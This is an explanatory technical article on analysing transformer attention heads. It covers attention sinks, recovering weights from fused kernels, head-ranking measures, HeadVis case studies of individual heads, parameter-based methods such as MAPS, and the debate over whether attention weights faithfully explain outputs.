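# Attention Head Analysis for Debugging and Verifying Large Language and Vision Models

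## How an attention head works and what can be read from it

A transformer is a neural network that makes a prediction from a sequence of items, such as pieces of text, squares of an image or slices of audio. Large language models are transformers, and so are many models for images, translation and speech. Most of a transformer's arithmetic handles each item separately, and information moves between items only in the attention heads. For every item it updates, a head computes weights between 0 and 1 over the items it can draw on, and copies information from them in those proportions. In attention head analysis, researchers study the heads one by one. They record the weights while a model runs, test what a head contributes, and use the results to trace a wrong answer to its source or to check that a right one rests on the relevant part of the input.

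There are many heads to study. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer, a translation model with eight heads in each attention layer. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 16,128 heads, with 128 in each of its 126 layers.

### Tokens, patches and the residual stream

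Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands of entries. The same word can be split differently depending on where it appears. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which can be one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", at the start of a paragraph. An attention map has one row and one column per token, so a single name may take up two rows and two columns.

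For images, the items are usually patches. A vision transformer cuts an image of *H* by *W* pixels into *HW/P²* squares of *P* by *P* pixels, so a 224-by-224 image with 16-pixel patches yields 196 patches. The model then flattens each patch's pixel values into one list and multiplies it by a learned matrix (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Attention Sink in Transformers*).

Either way, each item becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, whose length stays the same throughout the model. The model is a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention heads add their results to the vector, and then a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately, adds its own. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. Because layers only add to the stream, a late layer receives the original token's vector plus everything the earlier layers wrote, except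 where a layer has cancelled a contribution by adding its negative. After the final layer, a language model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and picks the next token from those scores.

### One head, step by step

Write $x_i$ for the residual-stream vector at position $i$. A head has three learned matrices that turn such vectors into a query, a key and a value:

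$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

These are short vectors, 64 numbers each in the original transformer against 512 in its residual stream. To decide how much position $i$ should draw on position $j$, the head takes the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key (multiply the entries pairwise, add up the results) and divides by the square root of the key's length, $d_k$:

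$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The division is meant to help training. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, so with 64 entries the raw scores would often reach 8 or −8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this large leave the next step with almost no gradient, the signal a network learns from. Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes the score sensitive to distance as well as content.

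A model that generates text must not draw on tokens that come later in the sequence. The causal mask prevents this by setting $s_{ij}$ to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$. A function named softmax then converts each row of scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im}}}$$

Masked positions get exactly 0, all others get something above 0, and the row sums to 1. Finally the head adds up the values in those proportions and multiplies the sum by a fourth learned matrix, the output projection $W_O$, which brings it back to the width of the residual stream:

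$$h_i = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here is one row with invented numbers. The tokens are "The", "dog" and "barked". Each key has four entries (so $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$), each value has two, and the query for "barked" is (1, 2, 0, 1).

| | The | dog | barked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| Dot product with the query | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Divided by 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
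| Exponential | 1.000 | 7.389 | 2.718 |
| Attention weight | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |
| Value | (0, 1) | (4, 0) | (0, 2) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The weighted sum of the values is (2.66, 0.58), which is mostly the content of "dog". If one score is 1 higher than another, its weight is about 2.7 times as large, whatever the remaining scores are.

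The full attention map stacks such rows. In a causal model, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the row for "The", the first token, is (1, 0, 0) in every head. For the same reason, the heatmap is a triangle, with the position being updated on one axis and the source position on the other.

Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as concatenating the outputs of all its heads and multiplying the result by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and adding the results, which is why we can talk about the contribution of a single head.

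### Where a head reads and what it copies

If $X$ holds the vectors of all positions, one per row, the steps above collapse into a single expression. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, write it in nearly this form; the scaling is restored here and the mask left out:

$$\text{head}(X) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right) X\, W_V W_O$$

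The four matrices occur only as two products. $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. $W_V W_O$, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes once it has attended. An attention map shows only the QK circuit's output.

Because the QK and OV circuits are separate, a head can promote wrong phrases along with right ones. Suppose a head in a small model helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit turns "keep" into higher scores for "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit raises both words whichever preposition attends to "keep", so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in one-layer models.

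It also means that heads with opposite effects can have the same heatmap. The same work reports hints that some heads attend mainly to the current token and write the negative of what they read, perhaps to clear space in the residual stream. Such a head has a bright diagonal on a heatmap, as does a head that reinforces the current token.

### Self-attention, cross-attention and images

In self-attention, queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Cross-attention takes the queries from the text that the model is generating and the keys and values from a separately encoded source. The original transformer used both. Its encoder processed the source sentence with unmasked self-attention, and its decoder generated the translation with masked self-attention over its own words and cross-attention over the encoder's output. A cross-attention map is a rectangular grid with one row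 per generated token and one column per source item, and the weights in each row sum to 1.

Most current language models have only a decoder, so a sentence and its translation sit in one sequence. The weights that link the two are a block inside a larger self-attention map. Each row of this block sums to less than 1 because the head also assigns weight to the instructions, the translation so far and anything else in the context.

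Vision-language models commonly work the same way. A vision encoder turns the image into patch vectors, a connector projects them to the width of the language model, and the model receives image tokens followed by text tokens as one sequence, $[V', T]$ in the notation of Su and colleagues. To see which image regions a generated word attended to, an analyst takes that word's row of attention weights, keeps the patch columns and folds them back into a grid over the picture. The weights on patches and text together sum to 1, so more weight on text leaves less for the image. When the image comes first under an ordinary causal mask, the question tokens can attend to the patches, but not the other way around.

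### Attention sinks

Attention maps often show a bright stripe at a position that seems to have nothing to do with the sentence. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) named these positions attention sinks. In language models the sink is usually the first token, often a marker for the beginning of the text. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a baseline model, the first token received 46.7 percent of attention averaged over the layers, and 83 percent in one layer. Barbero and colleagues found that the first token received almost 80 percent of attention for a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B.

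Attention sinks depend little on the meaning of the text. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average attention weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink on natural text and 91 percent had one on strings of random tokens. Sinks also formed in a model with only 14 million parameters.

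The common explanation for attention sinks is that softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to exactly one, even when no position holds anything useful (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). A head can harmlessly put most of that weight on a position with a very small value vector, because doing so adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker, whose value vector is the smallest in the sequence.

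Experiments that change the normalisation support the explanation. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with sigmoid attention, whose weights need not sum to 1, and no sinks formed. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that on a task where a head is needed only at a trigger position, any softmax model with low error must use a sink at every other position. A version with ReLU attention, which can output zero, solved the task without a sink. The proof covers only that kind of task, not language in general. But when Qiu and colleagues added a learned gate that can shrink a head's output, the first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent and the models improved, so capable language models can do without strong sinks.

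Barbero and colleagues add that doing nothing is useful because many layers of averaging would blur the positions into one another, and sinks slow this down. The small models they trained on 128-token contexts formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer contexts formed many. They also swapped single words in prompts to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" for "best", and the change spread much further through the model when the prompt lacked the start marker. This second test is weaker evidence because, in their own training runs, a model that had always seen the marker broke down when they removed it. The Gemma result may therefore partly reflect the same breakdown.

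Images have sinks too, typically on patches of plain background, so a heatmap over a photograph can highlight an empty corner of sky for the same reason that a text heatmap highlights the first token. However, *BOS Summary* (2026) points to recent work on vision-language models in which the sink carries global information that shapes the output, so a sink may not be empty.

The three-token row shows how a sink affects a heatmap. If the score of "The" is raised from 0 to 4 and its value is set to zero, the weights become 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. "Dog" still gets 2.7 times as much weight as "barked", but both now look dark on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Deleting the first column and rescaling the rest gives 0.731 and 0.269, which makes the pattern visible again but hides that the head was nearly switched off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows algebraically that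 the head's output is the rescaled mixture multiplied by one minus the sink's weight, here 0.156. Anyone who removes a sink from a map should also report its weight.

Developers have begun changing model designs to eliminate attention sinks, with uneven success. The Chinese company MiniMax gave each head an extra learnable slot to absorb spare attention, but *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that in several heads the first token remained a sink, and the company left the slot out of its final recipe. Other designs leave many layers without an ordinary attention map. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a leading open-weight model, lists 93 layers, of which 69, or about three quarters, use a form of linear attention. Those layers carry a fixed-size running state forward and have no softmax row over earlier tokens to plot. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, K3's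 successor, K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, keeps all 69 and switches the other 24 to gated sparse attention.

### Why attention looked readable, and what a weight leaves out

Earlier language networks were recurrent and compressed everything they had read into one hidden state, whose entries had no labels. An attention weight, by contrast, identifies which position receives information and which position supplies it. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace much of the early optimism about interpreting attention to these explicit token-to-token maps, which also resemble the way people read. Because the weights in a row sum to 1, they look like shares of responsibility. Vaswani and colleagues suggested in 2017 that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models", and printed examples of heads whose patterns followed sentence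 structure. Researchers have long disputed whether the weights reflect what drove an output, and they now test heads by removing or replacing their outputs as well as by inspecting their attention patterns.

The formulas show that an attention weight doesn't determine what a head copies. With a weight of 0.665 on "dog", the head could have copied information about the animal, the fact that the noun is singular, or almost nothing. What it copied depends on the value vector and the OV circuit, and the attention map shows neither.

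In Llama 3.1 405B, each attention head and the 127 others in its layer add to the same vector at the same time. Another head may supply the same information, in which case the first head hardly matters, or it may add the negative of the first head's output.

An attention map's token labels can mislead in deeper layers, because each position may by then hold information from other tokens as well as its own. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies something from "The" to "dog", and a head in layer 7 copies it from "dog" to "barked". The layer-7 map links "barked" to "dog", although the content came from "The". Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, and no single map shows it. Earlier heads can also alter the queries and keys of later ones, so where a later head attends may depend on words that its row of the map does not highlight. In a vision-language model, this mixing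 can start before the language model receives any input. If the vision encoder is a transformer, its attention layers have already passed information between image patches, so the vector for one patch may describe much of the scene.

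## Recording attention and working out what one head does

The software that runs a modern model normally discards attention weights, so an analyst who wants to inspect a head must first record them. The analyst then uses summary measures to narrow thousands of heads to a few, tests those few on ordinary text and invented sentences, and examines their weight matrices.

### Why the attention map is missing

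An attention map has an entry for every pair of positions, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the size of its map. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) estimate that the maps of one 32-head layer take up about a gigabyte for 4,000 tokens. Keeping the maps of every layer of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, would take 152 GiB at 8,400 tokens, more than their 94 GB graphics processor (GPU) could hold.

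Moving the attention map in and out of memory also takes time. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one on the chip. In Nvidia's A100, the main memory transfers up to 2 terabytes per second. The on-chip memory transfers about 19 terabytes per second, but each of the chip's 108 processing units has only 192 KB. A standard implementation of attention writes the scores to main memory, reads them back to apply softmax, writes the resulting weights, and reads those back to mix the values.

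Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, removed these transfers by fusing all the steps into one program that works on the chip. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values, computes their scores, adds the result to a partial output and moves on to the next block. The difficulty is softmax, whose denominator depends on every score in the row. The program therefore keeps a running maximum $m$ and a running sum $\ell$ for each row $i$, and updates both when a new block of keys $J$ arrives:

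$$m' = \max\Big(m,\ \max_{j \in J} s_{ij}\Big), \qquad \ell' = e^{\,m-m'}\,\ell + \sum_{j \in J} e^{\,s_{ij}-m'}$$

It rescales the partial output by the same factor, then divides by the final sum. The result is exact, but main memory never holds the map. In a test on GPT-2 medium with 1,024 tokens, memory traffic for a forward and backward pass fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds, even though the computation used more arithmetic. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) notes that fused attention of this kind is now the default in vLLM and SGLang, two common systems for serving language models.

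### Getting the weights back

The simplest fix is to turn off the fused code. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the "eager" setting selects a plain implementation that builds the whole map. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* describes how a user can also plug in a custom attention function, which receives the queries and keys and may return the weights. If the user registers this function without a matching mask function, the library passes it no mask, and the model may attend to later tokens without any error message. The user can detect this by checking the first row of the map, which in a causal model must be a 1 followed by zeros.

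For long texts and live systems, it is cheaper to recompute only the rows of interest. FlashAttention stores one number per row, the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so that training can rebuild the weights later. An analyst can use it in the same way:

$$L_i = \log \sum_m e^{s_{im}}, \qquad a_{ij} = e^{\,s_{ij} - L_i}$$

In the three-token example from the previous section, "barked" had scores of 0, 2 and 1, so $L$ is log 11.107, or 2.408. Once $L$ is known, each weight can be recovered from a single dot product. The weight on "dog", whose score is 2, is $e^{2-2.408}$, or 0.665.

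If the serving software doesn't expose $L$, the analyst has to capture queries and keys while the model runs. Fuxa and Macháček (2026), in *AlignAtt4LLM*, do this in a live speech translation system, which uses the recovered attention to decide how much of a draft translation to release. The procedure has four steps:

1. Copy the queries of the chosen rows and the keys of all positions, after the model has normalised them and applied the rotation that encodes position.
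2. Take the dot products and multiply them by the scaling factor that the layer itself uses.
3. Apply the same masks as the model, including any sliding window that limits how far back a layer can attend.
4. Apply softmax across all the permitted keys, and only then pick out the columns of interest.

It is easy to do the last step in the wrong order. In the previous section's attention sink example, "dog" had a weight of 0.114, but softmax over "dog" and "barked" alone would give it 0.731.

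On a set of test prompts, the attention weights that Fuxa and Macháček recovered differed from the ordinary implementation's by at most 0.012, and the average difference was at most 0.0004. Their system took 25.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 63.7 for an eager implementation, but most of the speedup came from vLLM, since the same recomputation inside the Transformers library took 59.0 milliseconds. vLLM's compiler would have deleted their recording code because nothing else in the model used its results, so they made the code return zero and added that zero to the layer's output.

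Recording a single head can take very little time. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that reading one head of a robot-control model takes 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 243 milliseconds to run the model. For vision-language models, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses standard attention in the layers that connect text to image and FlashAttention elsewhere, and prioritizes storing attention maps from layers 11 to 20.

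Another option is to save only the large weights. Blum and colleagues modified the fused program to export every weight above a threshold. The weights in a row sum to 1, so at most 20 of them can reach 0.05, however long the text is. On Llama 3.1 8B with inputs of 16,000 tokens, this lengthened the time between output tokens by 4.9 percent, while recomputing the scores lengthened it by 22.7 percent. This method discards the small weights, so an analyst can't calculate a row's exact entropy afterwards.

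Most research doesn't need this speed. TransformerLens and NNsight, two popular libraries for studying models, give easy access to internal states but run slowly. In the same tests, modifying a single layer increased the time between tokens by 443 percent with TransformerLens and 154 percent with NNsight. That would make them too slow for a public service, but it hardly matters for a study of a few hundred texts.

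### Narrowing thousands of heads

With the weights available, an analyst can compute a few numbers for each row, average them over many rows and texts, and rank the heads. In the table, $n_i$ is the number of positions that position $i$ can attend to.

| Measure | Definition | What an extreme value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised entropy | $-\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij} \,/\, \log n_i$ | Near 0, the head picks out one position. Near 1, it averages the whole context. |
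| Attention distance | $\sum_j a_{ij}\,(i-j)$ | Near 0, the head attends to the current token. A large value means long-range attention or a sink. |
| First-token share | $a_{i1}$ | Near 1, the head does little on this text. |
| Induction score | Mean of $a_{ij}$ over pairs where the token before $j$ is the same as token $i$ | Near 1, the head continues repeated sequences. |

The row for "barked" has a normalised entropy of 0.76, an attention distance of 0.85 and a first-token share of 0.09. Raising the score of "The" to 4 turns it into a sink, which lowers the entropy to 0.48 and increases the distance to 1.80. The head is now close to inactive, although these two measures make it look more focused and longer-range. It makes sense to check the first-token share before the other measures, and to recalculate entropy and distance with the sink removed.

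For images, the distance should be measured across the picture, not along the sequence. In a grid of 14 by 14 patches, two patches that touch vertically are 14 positions apart in the sequence. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026) handles this for video by first reordering the tokens along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps neighbours in space and time close together.

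Averages also hide rare behaviour. The Gemma 7B head described in the previous section, which attends sharply to apostrophes, usually attends to the start marker, so its average first-token share is high even though it has a clear function. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) calls such heads "dormant" outside their specific cases. Listing each head's highest weights alongside its averages helps find them. A share near 1 on every kind of text is more worrying and may mean that the head collapsed in training, as some did in BLOOM.

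None of these measures requires a stored map. The entropy of a row equals $L_i - \sum_j a_{ij} s_{ij}$, and fused code can accumulate that sum while it computes the head's output. The first-token share takes one extra dot product per row. The total weight a position receives from all later rows takes more computation, because the program must go through the scores twice. Volodichev and colleagues computed such measures for every head of Qwen3-8B, using only the rows of the model's answer. This added 16 percent to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4 percent at 35,000. They also found that rounding weights to 16 bits before summarising them made the errors hundreds to tens of thousands of times larger but barely changed the ranking of heads, so 16-bit maps are good enough for a first search.

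The induction score is used to detect induction heads. If a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, an induction head attends from the second "Ada" to "Lovelace", the token after the first "Ada", and raises the logit of "Lovelace" as the next token. The vector at "Lovelace" must already contain information about the token before it, which only an attention head in an earlier layer can have copied there. The induction head's QK circuit matches the current token against that information, and its OV circuit copies the attended token.

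The score counts only exact repeats, whether researchers compute it on repeated strings of random tokens or on ordinary text. Some researchers have replaced hand-written measures like this one with neural networks, such as AP-MAE, that scan attention maps for patterns.

### Opening up a single head

The measures produce a shortlist of heads but don't explain what each one does. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer that Anthropic built for working that out, and uses it on four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from 2024. The viewer starts with a scatter plot of all heads on whichever measures the user selects. Clicking on a head brings up passages from a broad text dataset, sorted by how strongly the head attends in them. The user can hover over a token to see where it attends, type in new sentences, and plot the head's queries, keys and outputs.

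HeadVis can also break an attention score into parts. Anthropic had separately trained a dictionary of 10 million features, which are directions in the residual stream that become active for recognisable properties of a text. If the vector at position $i$ is roughly a sum of features $u_f$ with strengths $\alpha_f$, and the vector at $j$ a sum of features $u_g$ with strengths $\beta_g$, then, leaving out the positional rotation, the score between them is roughly

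$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{f}\sum_{g} \alpha_f\, \beta_g\, \frac{u_f\, W_Q W_K^{\top}\, u_g^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

The largest terms identify the pairs of properties that made the head attend from $i$ to $j$. Luger and colleagues call this QK attribution. OV attribution does the same for the head's output. It lists features at the attended position alongside the features the head turned them into at the current position.

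### An induction head that matches rhymes

The first head seemed to be an ordinary induction head. In its top examples, the last token of "I'm" attended to whatever had followed an earlier "I'm". But in one poem, the strongest attention ran from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", even though "gleam" had not appeared before.

QK attribution explained the link. The top pair combined an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, on the query side, with a line break after an "ee" sound, on the key side. The OV circuit copied what it read, as in any induction head, so reading a line break raised the score of a line break. The head follows the usual induction procedure but matches sounds instead of identical tokens. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, the first items of two lists, or "aunt" with "uncle".

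The top examples were enough to show that something unusual was happening, and the attributions showed why. The induction score was the weakest of the three. It found heads in early layers that copy literally, but it can underrate heads in the middle of the model that copy more loosely, because it checks only for identical tokens.

### A head with three unrelated functions

Anthropic researchers had come across the second head in an earlier study of how the model breaks lines of text. It sits in an early layer and helps to work out the width of the current line by attending from one line break to the previous one. In the top examples from general text, it also links the pieces of years and long words that the tokenizer has split. For example, it attends from "776" to "1" in 1776, and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

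These might still have been a single behaviour inside the head, since different tokens can produce similar queries and keys. To check, Luger and colleagues took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and plotted their queries, keys and outputs using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which a set of vectors varies most. All three plots showed a separate cluster for each behaviour. PCA plots can mislead, because the visible differences may have no effect on the attention score and the important ones may lie in directions that the plot omits. Here the plots agreed with the examples, most of which fitted one of the three behaviours.

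QK attribution for the years paired "the current token is 1" with "the current token is 776", or whatever ending the year had, which suggested a rule covering every year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues then put each year into the same sentence and found that the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the examples nor the attributions had revealed this limit. An attribution explains one attention weight on one input, so finding where a behaviour stops requires testing many inputs.

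### A head that selects relevant content

Previous work had also examined the third head and found that it helps the model answer multiple-choice questions by attending to the correct option and copying its label. But none of its top examples in general text was a multiple-choice question, and it was hard to tell from the attention patterns what those examples had in common. PCA didn't help either, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed a single cloud.

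The first usable hypothesis came from the attributions. In a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a two-speaker dialogue, the key side had features for content that the model had marked as relevant, and the query side had features indicating that the model was about to produce such content. The OV circuit copied that content. Answering multiple-choice questions appears to be one case of a more general function.

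However, the features in the three examples were different, so the head might have been doing several jobs that looked alike. Luger and colleagues tested this by multiplying the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and checking which other features pointed in a similar direction after the same multiplication. The closest ones also marked relevant content, in many kinds of text, although they were almost at right angles to each other in the residual stream. When the team repeated the test with a year feature in the line-width head, the feature's nearest neighbours were all about years.

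They guess that the head has a single function but aren't fully convinced, and the evidence covers only a handful of examples. "Attends to relevant content" is also too vague to test. A person or another model could search the dataset for passages that contradict a sharper description.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

HeadVis can list the tokens that a head attends to and from most on average. For the fourth head, these were mostly places, with some people and sports teams. The head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for, which counts against the obvious guess that it links teams to their players.

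Luger and colleagues first tried sentences with one item that didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than Modrić, who did. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country on the list outside Europe. They then generated 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", each with one foreign city. In 98 percent of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. If attention didn't depend on which city was foreign, this would happen about 20 percent of the time.

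To explain this, Luger and colleagues compared the head's queries and keys by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices transform them, a country and its own cities have a similarity of 0.17. The head's QK circuit turns this positive similarity negative, which is why they named the behaviour same-set suppression.

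On general text, the head followed the rule much less closely. Some of its examples weren't about places at all, and others linked places in the same region. In one passage, the head's attention seemed to make no sense. It gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In the QK attribution, the largest contribution came from pairing a feature for Ivory Coast, active at "Ivory", with one for Zambia, active at "a". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues looked for a head that attended from "a" to that name, and found one in an earlier layer that wrote these same Zambian features into the vector at "a". A heatmap labels that position only as "a", so it doesn't show why the later head attends to it.

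To test the explanation, they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, which fits the explanation because it is well above Zambia's value, but it is less than a third of the original weight. Being a foreign country in a passage about Zambia therefore explains only part of the head's response to "Ivory Coast".

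For all four heads, QK attribution explains the score for only one pair of tokens at a time, but softmax makes each attention weight depend on every score in the row. A head could attend to A when it is present and to B otherwise by giving A a higher score. The attribution for B would look the same in both cases.

### What narrow prompts miss

Two of these heads each first became known through a single task. On general text, the line-width head also had two unrelated functions, and the answer-selection head's known function was probably a special case of a wider one. A label that comes from one task may therefore be a poor guide to what the head does elsewhere. An engineer who disabled the "line-width head" to fix a formatting fault could also affect how the model reads years and long words.

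But invented sentences are still needed. Testing with them made it possible to isolate same-set suppression, which was hard to recognise in the head's natural examples, and to find the cut-off at 1986. It is better to start with general text to find out what a head might be doing, test each idea with controlled sentences, and then return to general text to see how much of the head's behaviour the idea covers. The three behaviours covered most of what the line-width head does, but the one confirmed rule for the fourth head left much of its behaviour unexplained.

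Luger and colleagues selected these heads rather than sampling them at random, so we can't estimate from their cases how many heads have several functions. A method that identifies heads' functions from their parameters gives a rough count.

### Other viewers, and reading a head from its parameters

Two attention viewers predate HeadVis. BertViz (2019) draws lines between the tokens of one text, head by head. LM Transparency Tool, from Meta (2024), works backwards from a prediction and shows only the heads that mattered for it. Next to a head's attention map it displays a contribution map, whose values add up to the head's importance at that step instead of to 1. A sink that receives much attention but supplies little content should therefore look faint. Both tools start from a text the user has chosen, so they are convenient for investigating one output but don't show what a head does on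 other texts unless the user supplies them. The open-source version of HeadVis lets anyone browse a head across many texts, but users can't type in custom sentences or rank all heads by their attention between two given tokens, and both functions were important for the fourth head.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, take a different approach and don't run the model at all. Their method, MAPS, multiplies a head's OV circuit by the model's embedding matrix $E$, which turns tokens into vectors, and its unembedding matrix $U$, which turns vectors into token scores:

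$$M = E\, W_V W_O\, U$$

The entry in row $s$ and column $t$ estimates how much the head raises the score of token $t$ when it attends to token $s$. To test whether a head maps countries to capitals, MAPS takes a list of pairs such as France and Paris and checks how often the capital's entry is among the highest in the country's row (the top 10 in most models, the top 25 in Llama 3.1). MAPS classifies the head as having that function if this happens for at least 15 percent of the pairs. Repeating the test with the signs of the entries reversed finds heads that suppress the capital.

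Elhelo and Geva looked for 20 such relations in six language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared the results with what the heads promoted on real prompts. The correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals, but only 0.36 for a word and its last letter when the head could attend to the rest of the prompt. In Pythia 12B, switching off the heads that MAPS had linked to capitals cut accuracy on capital questions from 97 percent to zero, while switching off random heads lowered it only to 95 percent.

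MAPS also supports the lesson about narrow prompts. It found all the heads that earlier studies of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium had identified as copying names or recalling capitals. It also found similar heads that those studies had not reported, 25 in GPT-2 small and 46 in GPT-2 medium. Among the heads with at least one of the 20 relations, 38 percent in GPT-2 XL and 11 percent in Llama 3.1 70B had relations from more than one category, such as translation and factual knowledge. These numbers depend on the choice of relations and on the 15 percent threshold, so they are evidence that such heads are common but not an exact count.

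When there is no list of relations to check, MAPS can collect the tokens a head affects most strongly and have a language model describe the pattern. GPT-4o found a pattern for 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, including a head that turns "day" into "month" and "month" into "year". In a comparison with human judges, GPT-4o was correct about whether a pattern existed in 80 percent of cases. A related method, *Head Pursuit*, translates heads' outputs on sample inputs into vocabulary terms and ranks the heads by their relevance to a concept, in both text-only and vision-language models.

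Reading parameters is a quick way to survey a whole model, but MAPS can describe only behavior that fits into pairs of single tokens. It works less well in early layers, where GPT-4o found a pattern in 20 to 60 percent of heads, perhaps because those layers don't yet work in terms of output words. MAPS also leaves out the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends. An analyst who looked only at OV circuits would therefore miss both rhyme matching and same-set suppression. The rhyming head copies a line break like any other induction head and differs only in what it matches, and same-set suppression is a relation between queries and keys.

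## Whether attention weights show what drove the output

For several years, researchers published attention heatmaps to explain what their models had done, usually without checking that the highlighted words had influenced the output. Several groups tested this in 2019, and the resulting dispute, which began with small text classifiers, now extends to vision-language models.

Attention weights can be judged as explanations by their faithfulness, the degree to which they reflect what caused the model's output, or by their plausibility, the degree to which they convince a person. If a model labels a film review negative and its attention heatmap highlights "waste", the heatmap is plausible even if that word had no effect on the label. To test whether it is faithful, we can delete "waste" and see whether the label changes. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. In translation,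 Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) reported that attention weights often failed to link words to their translations but still largely explained the model's predictions. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) used human participants to study a separate question, whether heatmaps help the people who see them.

### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested a recurrent network that processes text in both directions and then averages its hidden states with a single attention layer. They trained it on ten datasets for text classification, question answering and inference. For each input, they ranked the words by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. The first used gradients, which measure how much the output would change in response to a tiny change in each word's input. The second, leave-one-out,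 used how much the output changed when they deleted each word in turn.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had an average τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. Across all the datasets, the average for gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients on IMDb rose to about 0.65. A recurrent network mixes neighbouring words into each hidden state, so a weight on the position of "waste" is also a weight on the words around it.

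Their second experiment changed only the attention weights. For one negative review, they shuffled the weights at random 100 times, and the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while moving the prediction by no more than 0.01. In the same review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was", and both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. The search found such alternatives for a large share of inputs. It mostly failed on hospital notes that the model had labelled as showing diabetes, where a few words are decisive.

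Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and leave-one-out aren't ground truth either. A long tail of irrelevant words could also lower τ, but that noise should affect every comparison, and leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on all but one dataset.

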